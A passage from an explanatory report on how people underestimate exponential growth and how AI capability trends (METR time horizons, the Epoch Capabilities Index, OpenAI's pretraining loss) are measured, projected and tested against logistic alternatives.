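| 25% | $87 | 79.5% | $7,523 | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92.3% | $1.1 trillion | 94.9% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 98.6% | $5.8 sextillion | 98.6% |
| 500% | $3.7 quadrillion | 98.6% | $13 nonillion | 94.5% |

At 10% interest for 20 years, people were only slightly more likely to guess too low than too high. At 50%, almost everyone guessed far too low. The typical errors that Meikle reports imply that people guessed a $1 deposit would grow to about $40 after 20 years and $135 after 40 years, when the correct 40-year figure is $11 million. Simple interest would have given $11 and $21, so people allowed for some compounding, but very little.

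Meikle also concluded that people become less accurate as growth gets faster, but he measured error as the dollar difference between the guess and the correct answer. This makes his result almost inevitable, because a correct answer in the trillions leaves much more room for error than one of $6.73. The percentages in the table are better evidence, and they stop rising once growth reaches about 50% a year.

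The ban on calculating is another limitation, as Meikle acknowledges, because people who make real decisions about technology can work out the numbers. Levy and Tasoff's participants were free to calculate and most still guessed too low, which partly answers this objection. But a government department that plans for AI has analysts, and neither study shows that analysts make the same mistake. A question about a bank deposit also doesn't show how people think about AI. Someone asked when computers will write a good screenplay may not extrapolate at all, but just think of the last computer-written story they read.

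### When the conclusion is unwelcome

Rapid AI progress could have consequences many people don't want, such as losing their jobs or living alongside machines smarter than they are. Meikle's last three studies tested whether people reject a forecast because they don't want its consequences, which would be motivated reasoning.

In one of them, 802 people chose a statement about how much more intelligent humans are than computers, or computers than humans, and then chose how fast computers improve, from 1% to 250% a year. A program calculated what the two answers implied for 50 years' time. For example, it told someone who said that humans were a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the result, from 1 to 7. Another group answered the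 same questions with "chimpanzees" in place of "humans".

People agreed slightly less when computers were overtaking humans (an average of 4.29) than when they were overtaking chimpanzees (4.54). The choice of species explained about 1% of the variation in their answers. Among the 318 people who had picked one of the three fastest growth rates, the gap was wider, with averages of 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees.

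Meikle's explanation is that people want humans to stay ahead and don't mind what happens to chimpanzees. But whatever people want, it is also easier to believe that computers will far surpass chimpanzees than humans. Both averages were above 4, the middle of the scale, so on the whole participants leaned towards accepting what their own numbers implied. Intelligence also has no agreed unit, so nobody can say what it means for a computer to become 50% more intelligent in a year, and a participant who accepted the arithmetic could reasonably have doubted the whole exercise.

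Meikle next gave 639 people four predictions about technology. One was that by 2060 computers and robots will be able to do most tasks humans can do today. One group read this neutral version, a second also read that this would give people the freedom to pursue their passions, and a third that it would create mass unemployment. Across the four predictions, average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral versions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones.

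This gap is larger than the one in the chimpanzee study. A randomly chosen person from the pleasant group would agree more strongly than one from the unpleasant group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean that the wording had no effect. However, the unpleasant versions added claims that a person could doubt on the evidence. One said that by 2040 all cars on the road would drive themselves, and that humans would therefore no longer be allowed to drive. Someone could believe the prediction about cars but doubt the one about the law. The pleasant version said only that people could sleep or watch films on the way, which is hard to dispute once the car drives itself.

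The final study combined unwelcome conclusions with fast growth. Meikle told 909 people that computers and robots would soon either help with or replace 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs, and that this number would then rise by 50,000, 10% or 50% a year. At these rates, the prediction was that computers would help with or replace essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, respectively. The "help" version predicted prosperity and free time for hobbies, while the "replace" version predicted unemployment and poverty.

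Agreement averaged 4.09 for the welcome future and 3.48 for the unwelcome one. It also fell as growth got faster, from 3.99 for the slowest rate to 3.63 for the fastest. Meikle had predicted that the two effects would strengthen each other, with people underestimating growth most when its result was unwelcome. This interaction was not statistically significant, though he points out that it might have been with a larger sample. The effect of the growth rate is hard to interpret, since a person who understands compounding may still doubt that anything will grow by 50% a year for 37 years.

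Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) reports two experiments on the same questions. Several hundred Americans took part, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. In one question, participants imagined that AI had become as intelligent as humans in 20 years' time, and said how positive they felt about that future. Meikle and Bonner concluded that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and that they reject the unwelcome implications of fast progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. This agrees with the thesis, but the same researcher led both projects, so a replication by another team would be more convincing.

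The university's article also contains a good example of the bias. It says that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

In these experiments, people agreed less with a statement when it had an unpleasant consequence, which supports a modest effect of motive on what people say they believe. The participants in Meikle's thesis all came from one website, were paid less than a dollar for a few minutes' work, and gained nothing by being right. None of them had to make a decision that depended on their forecast. The experiments don't show that wishful thinking makes anyone expect a particular AI ability later than they otherwise would.

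*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* argues that the small effects found in experiments understate the influence of bias, because bias enters at several stages of thinking and can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Someone worried about their job might read fewer articles about AI, trust the alarming ones less and remember AI's failures best, and these small biases could add up to a large one. This is plausible, but no study has measured the combined effect on beliefs about AI. The argument applies equally to people who would like AI to advance quickly.

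### Motives that push estimates up

Many people do have reasons to want fast progress. A company that sells AI attracts more customers and investors when they expect the technology to improve, and a researcher may hope that a life's work is close to success. Someone who campaigns about the dangers of AI has a stronger case if those dangers are near. The same essay on motivated reasoning warns about bias in the study of AI risk itself, where there is little direct evidence to correct it.

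Meikle's thesis includes an example of an expert who expected too much. In a pilot study, he asked 100 people when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States, and their median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, told him that it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030, and called this more pessimistic than most experts' views. Meikle used the contrast to suggest that the public would be surprised by how soon self-driving cars became common. But 2025 has passed and people still drive nearly all of those miles themselves, so the public's answer now looks safer. We can't tell from one forecast whether hope influenced Russell, but people who give a later date than an expert aren't necessarily underestimating the pace of progress.

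A person can also have high expectations of AI in general and still make an exception for themselves. Meikle cites a Gallup survey from early 2018 in which about three-quarters of Americans were optimistic about AI's effect on their lives. Nearly as many thought it would destroy more jobs than it created, but most did not expect to lose their own. If wishful thinking explains this, it has affected only what they predict for themselves, not what they predict for the technology, and a survey about AI in general would miss it.

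### What helps people judge growth better

Stating growth as a doubling time is the most useful remedy and one of the simplest. Schonger and Sele tested this on 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 in Switzerland. Their 227 participants were nearly all university students in subjects such as law, medicine and architecture. Each participant read about a country with 974 infections and estimated, without a calculator, how many it would have after 30 days.

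One group read that infections grew by 26% a day, and the other read that they doubled every three days, which is almost exactly the same rate. Both groups then answered a question about slower growth, of 9% a day or a doubling every eight days. They also estimated how many infections the country would avoid by slowing the spread from the fast rate to the slow one.

| Question | Correct answer | Median with growth rate | Median with doubling time | Too low with growth rate | Too low with doubling time |
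|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |
| Cases after fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
| Cases avoided | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% | 87% |

For fast growth, the median answer was 17 times higher when people had the doubling time instead of the growth rate. This is probably because a doubling time lets people count doublings. Thirty days contain ten periods of three days, so the 974 cases double ten times, which multiplies them by about a thousand. Few people can compound 26% a day in their head. The rule of 72 from the start of this report converts a growth rate into a doubling time. For 26% a day, it gives 72 divided by 26, or a little under three days.

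Even with doubling times, two-thirds of people guessed too low for fast growth, and their median answer was about a quarter of the correct one. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it either. News reports at the time were full of warnings about exponential growth, and when Schonger and Sele asked how other participants had done, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group said that most had guessed too low.

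The question about avoided infections was the hardest, although its answer is just the difference between the answers to the other two. Schonger and Sele randomised the order of the questions, so their results show how much it helps to take the problem in steps. When people given doubling times saw this question first, their answers came to only about 14% of the difference between their own two totals. When they had already estimated the totals, the figure was 81%. For people given growth rates, it rose from 37% to 69%. These figures exclude people whose answers were inconsistent, such as those who expected more cases from the slower growth. Still, the results suggest that when comparing two forecasts of AI, it helps to work out where each one leads before judging how much the difference between them matters.

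A reminder that growth is not steady can help if it includes the doubling time. In an experiment reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Americans guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each day of a week in March 2020. Some first read that people often imagine a steady increase, but that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the guesses of those who had not read this.

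The evidence on graphs is mixed. Levy and Tasoff showed some participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate, but this didn't change their answers. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each looked at 20 graphs and predicted how an epidemic would continue. They underestimated its growth most on an ordinary linear axis, especially when the epidemic was already well advanced. They came much closer on a logarithmic axis, though that only helps readers who notice the axis is logarithmic.

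Timmers and Wagenaar found that people are also much better at continuing a series when the numbers go down instead of up. Forecasters can often use this by restating a growing quantity as a shrinking one. For example, if the number of pages an AI system can translate for a dollar doubles every year, the price of a page halves every year. The information is the same, but the falling series may be easier to continue correctly.

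Where the numbers are available, calculating is better than any of these aids. Meikle gives the example of the Human Genome Project. In 1990, scientists planned to decode the human genome in 15 years, although they had decoded only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year, a pace that would have taken 10,000 years. They expected computers to speed up exponentially, and they finished in 13 years. If their yearly output had doubled each year, they would also have finished in the thirteenth year. Someone judging by feel would probably not have predicted this. However, the project is a famous success, and people are less likely to remember a project that relied on a doubling that never came.

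The same arithmetic applies to AI. If a measure of AI ability doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years and grows by a factor of 2^6, or 64. Someone who extends the first doubling in a straight line adds the starting amount every four months and expects the measure to grow only sevenfold. The middle column below uses Levy and Tasoff's formula with their median *α* of 0.53.

| Months | Straight line | Typical bias (*α* = 0.53) | Doubling every four months |
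|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 16 | 5 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 20 | 6 | 10.7 | 32 |
| 24 | 7 | 15.6 | 64 |

A person with the typical bias does better than the straight line but still expects only a quarter of the growth. After four months all three columns are the same, so someone who checked their forecast then would find it exactly right.

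## Measuring how fast AI is improving and projecting it forward

The four-month doubling time in that table is close to a rate measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, so the scale can run from seconds to months and, unlike a test score, has no ceiling at 100%. Forecasters can therefore fit a growth rate to several years of results instead of guessing one.

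### From timed tasks to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program that does it, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

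To find these times, the researchers hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They dropped the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the rest for each task. If one person takes half an hour and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour long. They had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

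AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a sliding score, they set the pass mark at human performance. They then fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results, to turn the length of a task into a chance of success:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means choosing the *h* and *β* that best match the agent's record. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

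Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Its odds of success are even at 60 minutes and 4 to 1 at 12 minutes, so they quadruple when the task gets five times shorter. If that pattern holds at other lengths, a task of about two and a half minutes has odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, and a five-hour task has odds of 1 to 4, or 20%.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the gap can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. People who needed reliable work would therefore have seen almost no improvement, even though those who could check the output and discard half of it would have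 seen a big one.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to log₂ *h*. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For the 80% horizon, it was 204 days.

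Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any one model's horizon. They test all the models on the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to be easy for AI, every horizon comes out too long. That shifts the whole line up on the chart but leaves its slope about right.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long an AI agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon can also fail at some two-hour tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

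The human times also come from people who were new to the work. Contractors whom Kwa and colleagues gave real software problems took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the software. A two-hour task on METR's scale may therefore take an insider less than half an hour. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and AI does worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

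### How seven months became 129 days

The original study already contained a hint that progress had sped up, because o3 lay well above the long-run line. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and estimated the doubling time again. The answer depends on which models go into the fit:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
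| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the 2019 row uses their original horizons in both columns. The doubling time is shorter for later starting years, as expected if progress has sped up. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate but none for the 89-day estimate, which is based on fewer models.

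A figure of 129 days has also circulated. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* takes it from the results file behind METR's chart, which covers 26 models through April 2026. The figure is close to the 131 days METR published in January. The difference probably reflects the models METR added in the spring and a statistical mistake it corrected in March.

Some of the speed-up came from the change of tasks. The models themselves had not changed, but METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. Other tasks can give quite different rates. Using the same method, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days for models from the same year on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports.

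METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

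On METR's expanded tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in early 2025. Much of the growth since 2023 was in the range where each doubling takes less improvement in ability, so the same rate of improvement may now produce doublings that take longer than 129 days. Above 30 minutes, the relationship Nguyen and Fithian found is close to METR's, so they give no reason to expect doublings to become even harder as horizons grow.

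### A projection from February to December 2026

A simple projection needs only a starting level and a doubling time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The estimate is about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At 129 days per doubling, the 303 days from early February to early December allow 2.35 doublings, which multiply the horizon by 5.1.

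| Doubling time | Growth in ten months | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (static model) | ×1 | 5 | 12 | 66 |
| Seven months | ×2.7 | 13 | 32 | 178 |
| 129 days | ×5.1 | 25 | 61 | 336 |
| 89 days | ×10.6 | 53 | 127 | 699 |

Most people would quote the middle column of results. A static model gives 12 hours, the original doubling time gives 32, and the 129-day doubling time gives 61, or about a week and a half of full-time work. Someone who read about Claude Opus 4.6 in February and hasn't updated their estimate since could be off by a factor of five.

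But the uncertainty about the starting point is larger than the difference between the two main growth rates. The upper end of METR's interval (66 hours) is 13 times the lower end (5 hours). That is 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the faster rate. The interval is also lopsided, since the upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate, while the central estimate is only 2.4 times the lower end.

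METR has too few long tasks to measure the time horizons of the most capable agents precisely. To estimate an agent's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. The expanded set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even this set as nearly saturated by February. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the data show that its horizon is long but give little indication of how long.

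Small choices in the analysis then start to matter. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. With horizons doubling every 129 days, a 20% cut is about six weeks of progress, so the mistake was minor compared with the shortage of tasks.

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Both the 32-hour and the 61-hour projections are above that limit, so readers can't use METR's chart to tell which was closer, even in December.

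Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is presumably at a 50% success rate, because Naam's own comparisons at 80% imply less than ten hours. Todd's estimate is closer to the seven-month projection, but he converted it from scores on other benchmarks, so it does not replace testing models on tasks that long.

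The static figure is the least accurate. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring, at four hours. If its 50% horizon was at least four times as long, as it was for the models that Kwa and colleagues studied, it was already at least 16 hours in the spring. The horizon for December on tasks like METR's is probably several working days, but nobody has measured it well enough to tell whether it is 30 hours or 60.

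In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that the 50% horizon would pass one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Reaching 167 hours from the February 2026 horizon of 12 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Even at the original doubling time of seven months, this newer starting point moves the date to spring 2028, before their range begins. A doubling time of 129 days moves it to June 2027.

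### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster who relies on one measure can mistake a quirk of its tasks for a change in AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index partly guards against this by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that each model has a single underlying ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, then estimates the values that best explain the scores. When models get close to the maximum score on one benchmark, harder benchmarks can still measure further improvement.

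Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024. Both speedups began at roughly the time that reasoning models arrived and developers started using more reinforcement learning. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before answering, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

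The index behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Steady growth of ten points a year would then mean two doublings a year, and if the index starts rising twice as fast, the doubling time halves. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Even this interval of about seven points covers nearly one and a half doublings by this rule, or a factor of about 2.6 in task length.

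An index can't measure progress on work that no benchmark covers. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the easiest tasks to use for reinforcement learning. AI companies may therefore be improving their models fastest at the kind of task that the index and the time horizon measure. If so, the agreement between the two is weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving overall than it appears to be.

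The acceleration in AI progress since 2024 may be real but limited to a narrower range of tasks than a single "capability" score suggests. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The fourth used scores from WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning problems, and a single straight line fitted those scores best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits.

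### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public benchmarks also leave out unreleased models. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from these models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff, then published its assessment on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

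METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* restates the finding as Anthropic having made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

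Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-times speed-up when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. It also noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. For example, if scores used to rise by 8 points a year and now rise by 15.2, the current rate is 1.9 times the earlier one. If the earlier rate had been a more normal 10 points, the current rate would be only about 1.5 times as high.

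Anthropic's figure also doesn't apply to the whole field. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leaders. If a company starts the year 10 points behind the leader and catches up while the leader gains its usual 10 points, the company has gained 20. It has improved twice as fast as the leader, but the best available AI has improved no faster than before.

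The cause of the speed-up affects how long it might last. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, and it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If AI is speeding up AI research, there is reason to expect the rate to keep rising, but if spending is the cause, the outlook depends on how long spending can grow.

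Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some of the remaining evidence is very weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers little weight, because staff had put little effort into them and one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. The gap between 12 and 2 is a reason not to use self-reports to set a growth rate.

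### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks measure finished models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a measure from an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. The measure is the model's loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5 is 0.99, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between e^0.99, or 2.7, equally likely tokens.

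OpenAI measures this on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and recent models have scored below 0.8. A model that scored about 0.76 started producing major results when OpenAI began giving it open mathematical problems.

OpenAI's chart of these losses shows their decline accelerating steeply in 2026, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. In those laws, each time computing power grows by a constant factor, the part of the loss that a model can still remove shrinks by a constant factor. If computing power grows at a steady exponential rate, that part might go from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1, so each drop is smaller than the last. Faster drops mean that computing power grew faster than before or that training methods improved. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small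 part to automation.

AI as a whole has not sped up as sharply as this curve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that period, OpenAI's models became far more capable through reasoning and other training after the pretraining stage, but the loss doesn't reflect those gains. The curve looks so steep in 2026 partly because this measure had been almost flat before. Someone watching only the loss in 2025 would have thought progress had nearly stopped.

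The record has technical weaknesses too. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress and made the baseline look flatter. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

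Nobody knows the minimum possible loss either, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. As models approach the minimum, the curve will flatten even if each small drop brings a larger gain in ability.

Despite these faults, the loss is a useful early sign of improvement. It does not depend on which tasks a benchmark's makers chose, and it can fall months before anyone has built products on the new model. Companies can also compare results if they use the same text and tokens. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

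### When the rate itself changes

These measures give different estimates of how much progress has sped up, but most show some acceleration. A dynamic model that assumes a fixed growth rate can therefore go out of date too, though more slowly than a static model. For example, someone who learned in March 2025 that horizons double every seven months, and never checked again, has a static belief about the rate.

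To allow for a changing rate, let *r* be the number of doublings per day at the start. If the rate stays constant, there are *rd* doublings after *d* days. If the rate changes steadily by *c* each day, there are *rd* + ½*cd*² doublings. On a logarithmic chart, the line curves up when *c* is positive and flattens when *c* is negative.

The next table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and a doubling time of 129 days. In one case the growth rate falls steadily to half its initial value by December 2026, and in another it rises steadily to twice its initial value, roughly the size of the change METR found at Anthropic. After December each rate stays constant.

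| Doublings per day | Horizon in December 2026 | Horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall to half by December 2026 | 41 hours | 109 hours |
| Stay constant | 61 hours | 434 hours |
| Rise to double by December 2026 | 138 hours | about 7,000 hours |

In December 2026, the highest figure is a little over three times the lowest. A year later it is more than sixty times the lowest, and the figures range from less than three weeks of full-time work to about three and a half years. A constant rate is usually good enough for planning the next few months, when the error in the starting level matters more, but a plan that covers several years depends almost entirely on the assumption about how the rate will change.

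Past data alone can't show which growth curve AI progress will follow. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, which grows faster than any exponential, on its time-horizon results up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. But *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted several growth curves using a statistical model that estimates the time horizons and the trend together. The curves described past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Choosing between them requires evidence about what drives the growth and whether it can continue.

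## Deciding whether a trend will continue or flatten

Every exponential trend eventually ends, and people often raise this as an objection to projections like these. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and no measure of AI ability can keep doubling forever. But we can't infer from this when a trend will flatten. It could be next year or in 2045, and anyone making plans for 2028 needs to know which to expect.

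### A turning point in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's 50% time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point fell on 6 June 2025.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, where growth starts to slow. For models released soon after this curve's inflection point, METR estimated time horizons of 110 minutes (xAI's Grok 4, July 2025) and 137 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025). The curve therefore implies a ceiling of about four hours, roughly double those estimates.

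A curve alone gives no reason for growth to stop, so Ge and colleagues also proposed one. They divide AI ability into base ability, which comes from training larger models on more data, and reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. In their account, base ability grew quickly until scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the overall trend going. Their formula multiplies the two:

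horizon = *γ*₁ × *B* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *R*)

*B* (base ability) and *R* (reasoning) each follow a logistic curve over time, *R* applies only to reasoning models, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set the scale. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes a strong one much better. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would do so on 6 June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then level off.

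Several S-curves multiplied together can look like one long exponential because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If one factor slows while another speeds up, their product can keep growing at much the same rate. Growth ends when the last factor flattens and nothing replaces it.

Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with any number of logistic curves whose turning points are evenly spaced. All of these curves grow from the start, so growth in the total slows each time one passes its turning point. METR's trend instead sped up after 2024. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can allow for a speed-up, because reasoning adds nothing to it until reasoning models exist.

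The same arithmetic can support the opposite forecast. Fisher and Severini describe the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology follows an S-curve, but new technologies keep arriving, so overall progress stays exponential. Ge and colleagues accept that AI's growth could continue if breakthroughs keep coming but, unlike Kurzweil, they don't think anyone can count on that. A curve fitted to past horizons can't show who is right. Forecasts of endless acceleration have also been wrong before. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

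Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible. They say their goal is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

### Why the logistic curve fits so well

To compare curves, Ge and colleagues squared the gap between each model's predicted and measured horizons, then averaged the results. The last column below shows the square root of that average, assuming the horizons are in minutes, which fits the size of the numbers.

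| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve clearly fits best when errors are measured in minutes, but those errors depend almost entirely on the latest models. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 2 minutes instead of 2 seconds, the estimate is 60 times too long, but the squared error is only about 4. If the curve misses Grok 4's 110 minutes by just 10%, the squared error is 121. A curve can therefore be badly wrong about the early years and still have the smallest error in minutes, as long as it passes close to the last few points. METR instead fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons,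 where only ratios matter, and on that scale the GPT-2 mistake counts about 1,800 times as much as the Grok 4 mistake.

Another problem is that the curves in the table were not all fitted in the same way. The exponential version of the formula, in the last row, has eight times the error of METR's curve. The two curves are the same when *γ*₂ is zero, so a fit that minimized this error would do at least as well as METR's. Ge and colleagues instead fitted the exponential version to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks. The single logistic is the only curve they fitted by minimizing the error in the table. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it, and that their formula has more parameters than METR's.

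METR raises a more basic objection to logistic fits. The left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so if all the data come from the left side, small differences in them can produce wildly different ceilings. The logistic series in the first table of this report is a good example. It starts at 1 and at first doubles with every step. If those two facts are known and the value at step 6 is *y*, the ceiling is

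*K* = 63*y* / (64 − *y*)

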